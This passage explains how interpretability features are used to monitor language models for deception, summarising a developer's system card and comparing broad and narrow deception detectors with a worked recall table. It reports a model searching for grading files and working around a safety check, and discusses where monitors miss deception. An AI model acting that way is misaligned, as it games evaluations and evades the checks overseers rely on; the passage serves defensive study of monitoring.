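Developers describe their tests of a new model in documents called system cards. According to its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an SAE to monitor the model's training. The company chose concepts in advance, including deception, reward hacking and unsafe behaviour, and used contrasting pairs of examples to identify features for them. It then periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged those where a feature's highest activation was in the 99th percentile of a reference set.

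Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. Anthropic discarded groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a text about deception or a fictional character's lie. Staff then read the most worrying of the rest. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files that specified how its work would be graded.

The percentile threshold limits how many transcripts people have to review, but it doesn't determine how many deceptive ones fall below it. An active feature also needs interpretation. In another case, features for secrecy and policy violations were active while the model worked around a safety check. A second tool, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the evasion rather than a belief that it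 was wrong.

The company also reports that features for transgressive actions made such actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, again analyzes the model's internals, as part of its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is.

### One broad detector, several narrow ones, or both

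We can compare these options using the worked example, again assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the broad detector catches 90 per cent of four kinds of deception and 10 per cent of the fifth. Each narrow detector catches 90 per cent of its own kind at the same false-alarm rate, and for simplicity we assume it catches nothing else.

| Detectors | Total false alarms | Recall, kinds equally common | Recall, fifth kind 80% of cases |
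|---|---|---|---|
| One broad, at 1% | 1% | 74% | 26% |
| Five narrow, at 1% each | 4.9% | 90% | 90% |
| Five narrow, at 0.2% each | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| One broad and one narrow for the fifth kind, at 0.5% each | 1% | 85% | 86% |

With total false alarms held at 1 per cent, the combination does best because it adds a detector only where the broad one is weak. The combination works only if the auditor already knows about the fifth kind and has examples of it. Only the broad detector has a chance of catching a sixth kind that nobody has thought of.

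The evidence fits this arrangement fairly well. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results support a broad detector for knowing falsehoods, and Natarajan and colleagues' results support adding narrow ones for specific threats. If truth directions range from general to specific, as has been proposed, we would also expect both kinds of detector to be useful. AgentDecept is a reason to check that narrow detectors catch enough to justify their false alarms before adding them.

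The right number also depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm blocks a user's request, 4.9 per cent may be far too many. If an alarm only sends a transcript to a second model for checking, as in Anthropic's pipeline, the auditor can use more detectors and lower thresholds.

To estimate how well a detector would catch unfamiliar kinds of deception, an auditor can leave one kind out of both training and threshold setting, measure recall on it, and repeat for every kind. The lowest recall is a more cautious estimate than the average. The kinds left out should differ in more than subject matter, and should include spontaneous deception and true but misleading statements. A new kind of deception could still be unlike all of them, so the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of honesty than a confirmed alarm is of deception.
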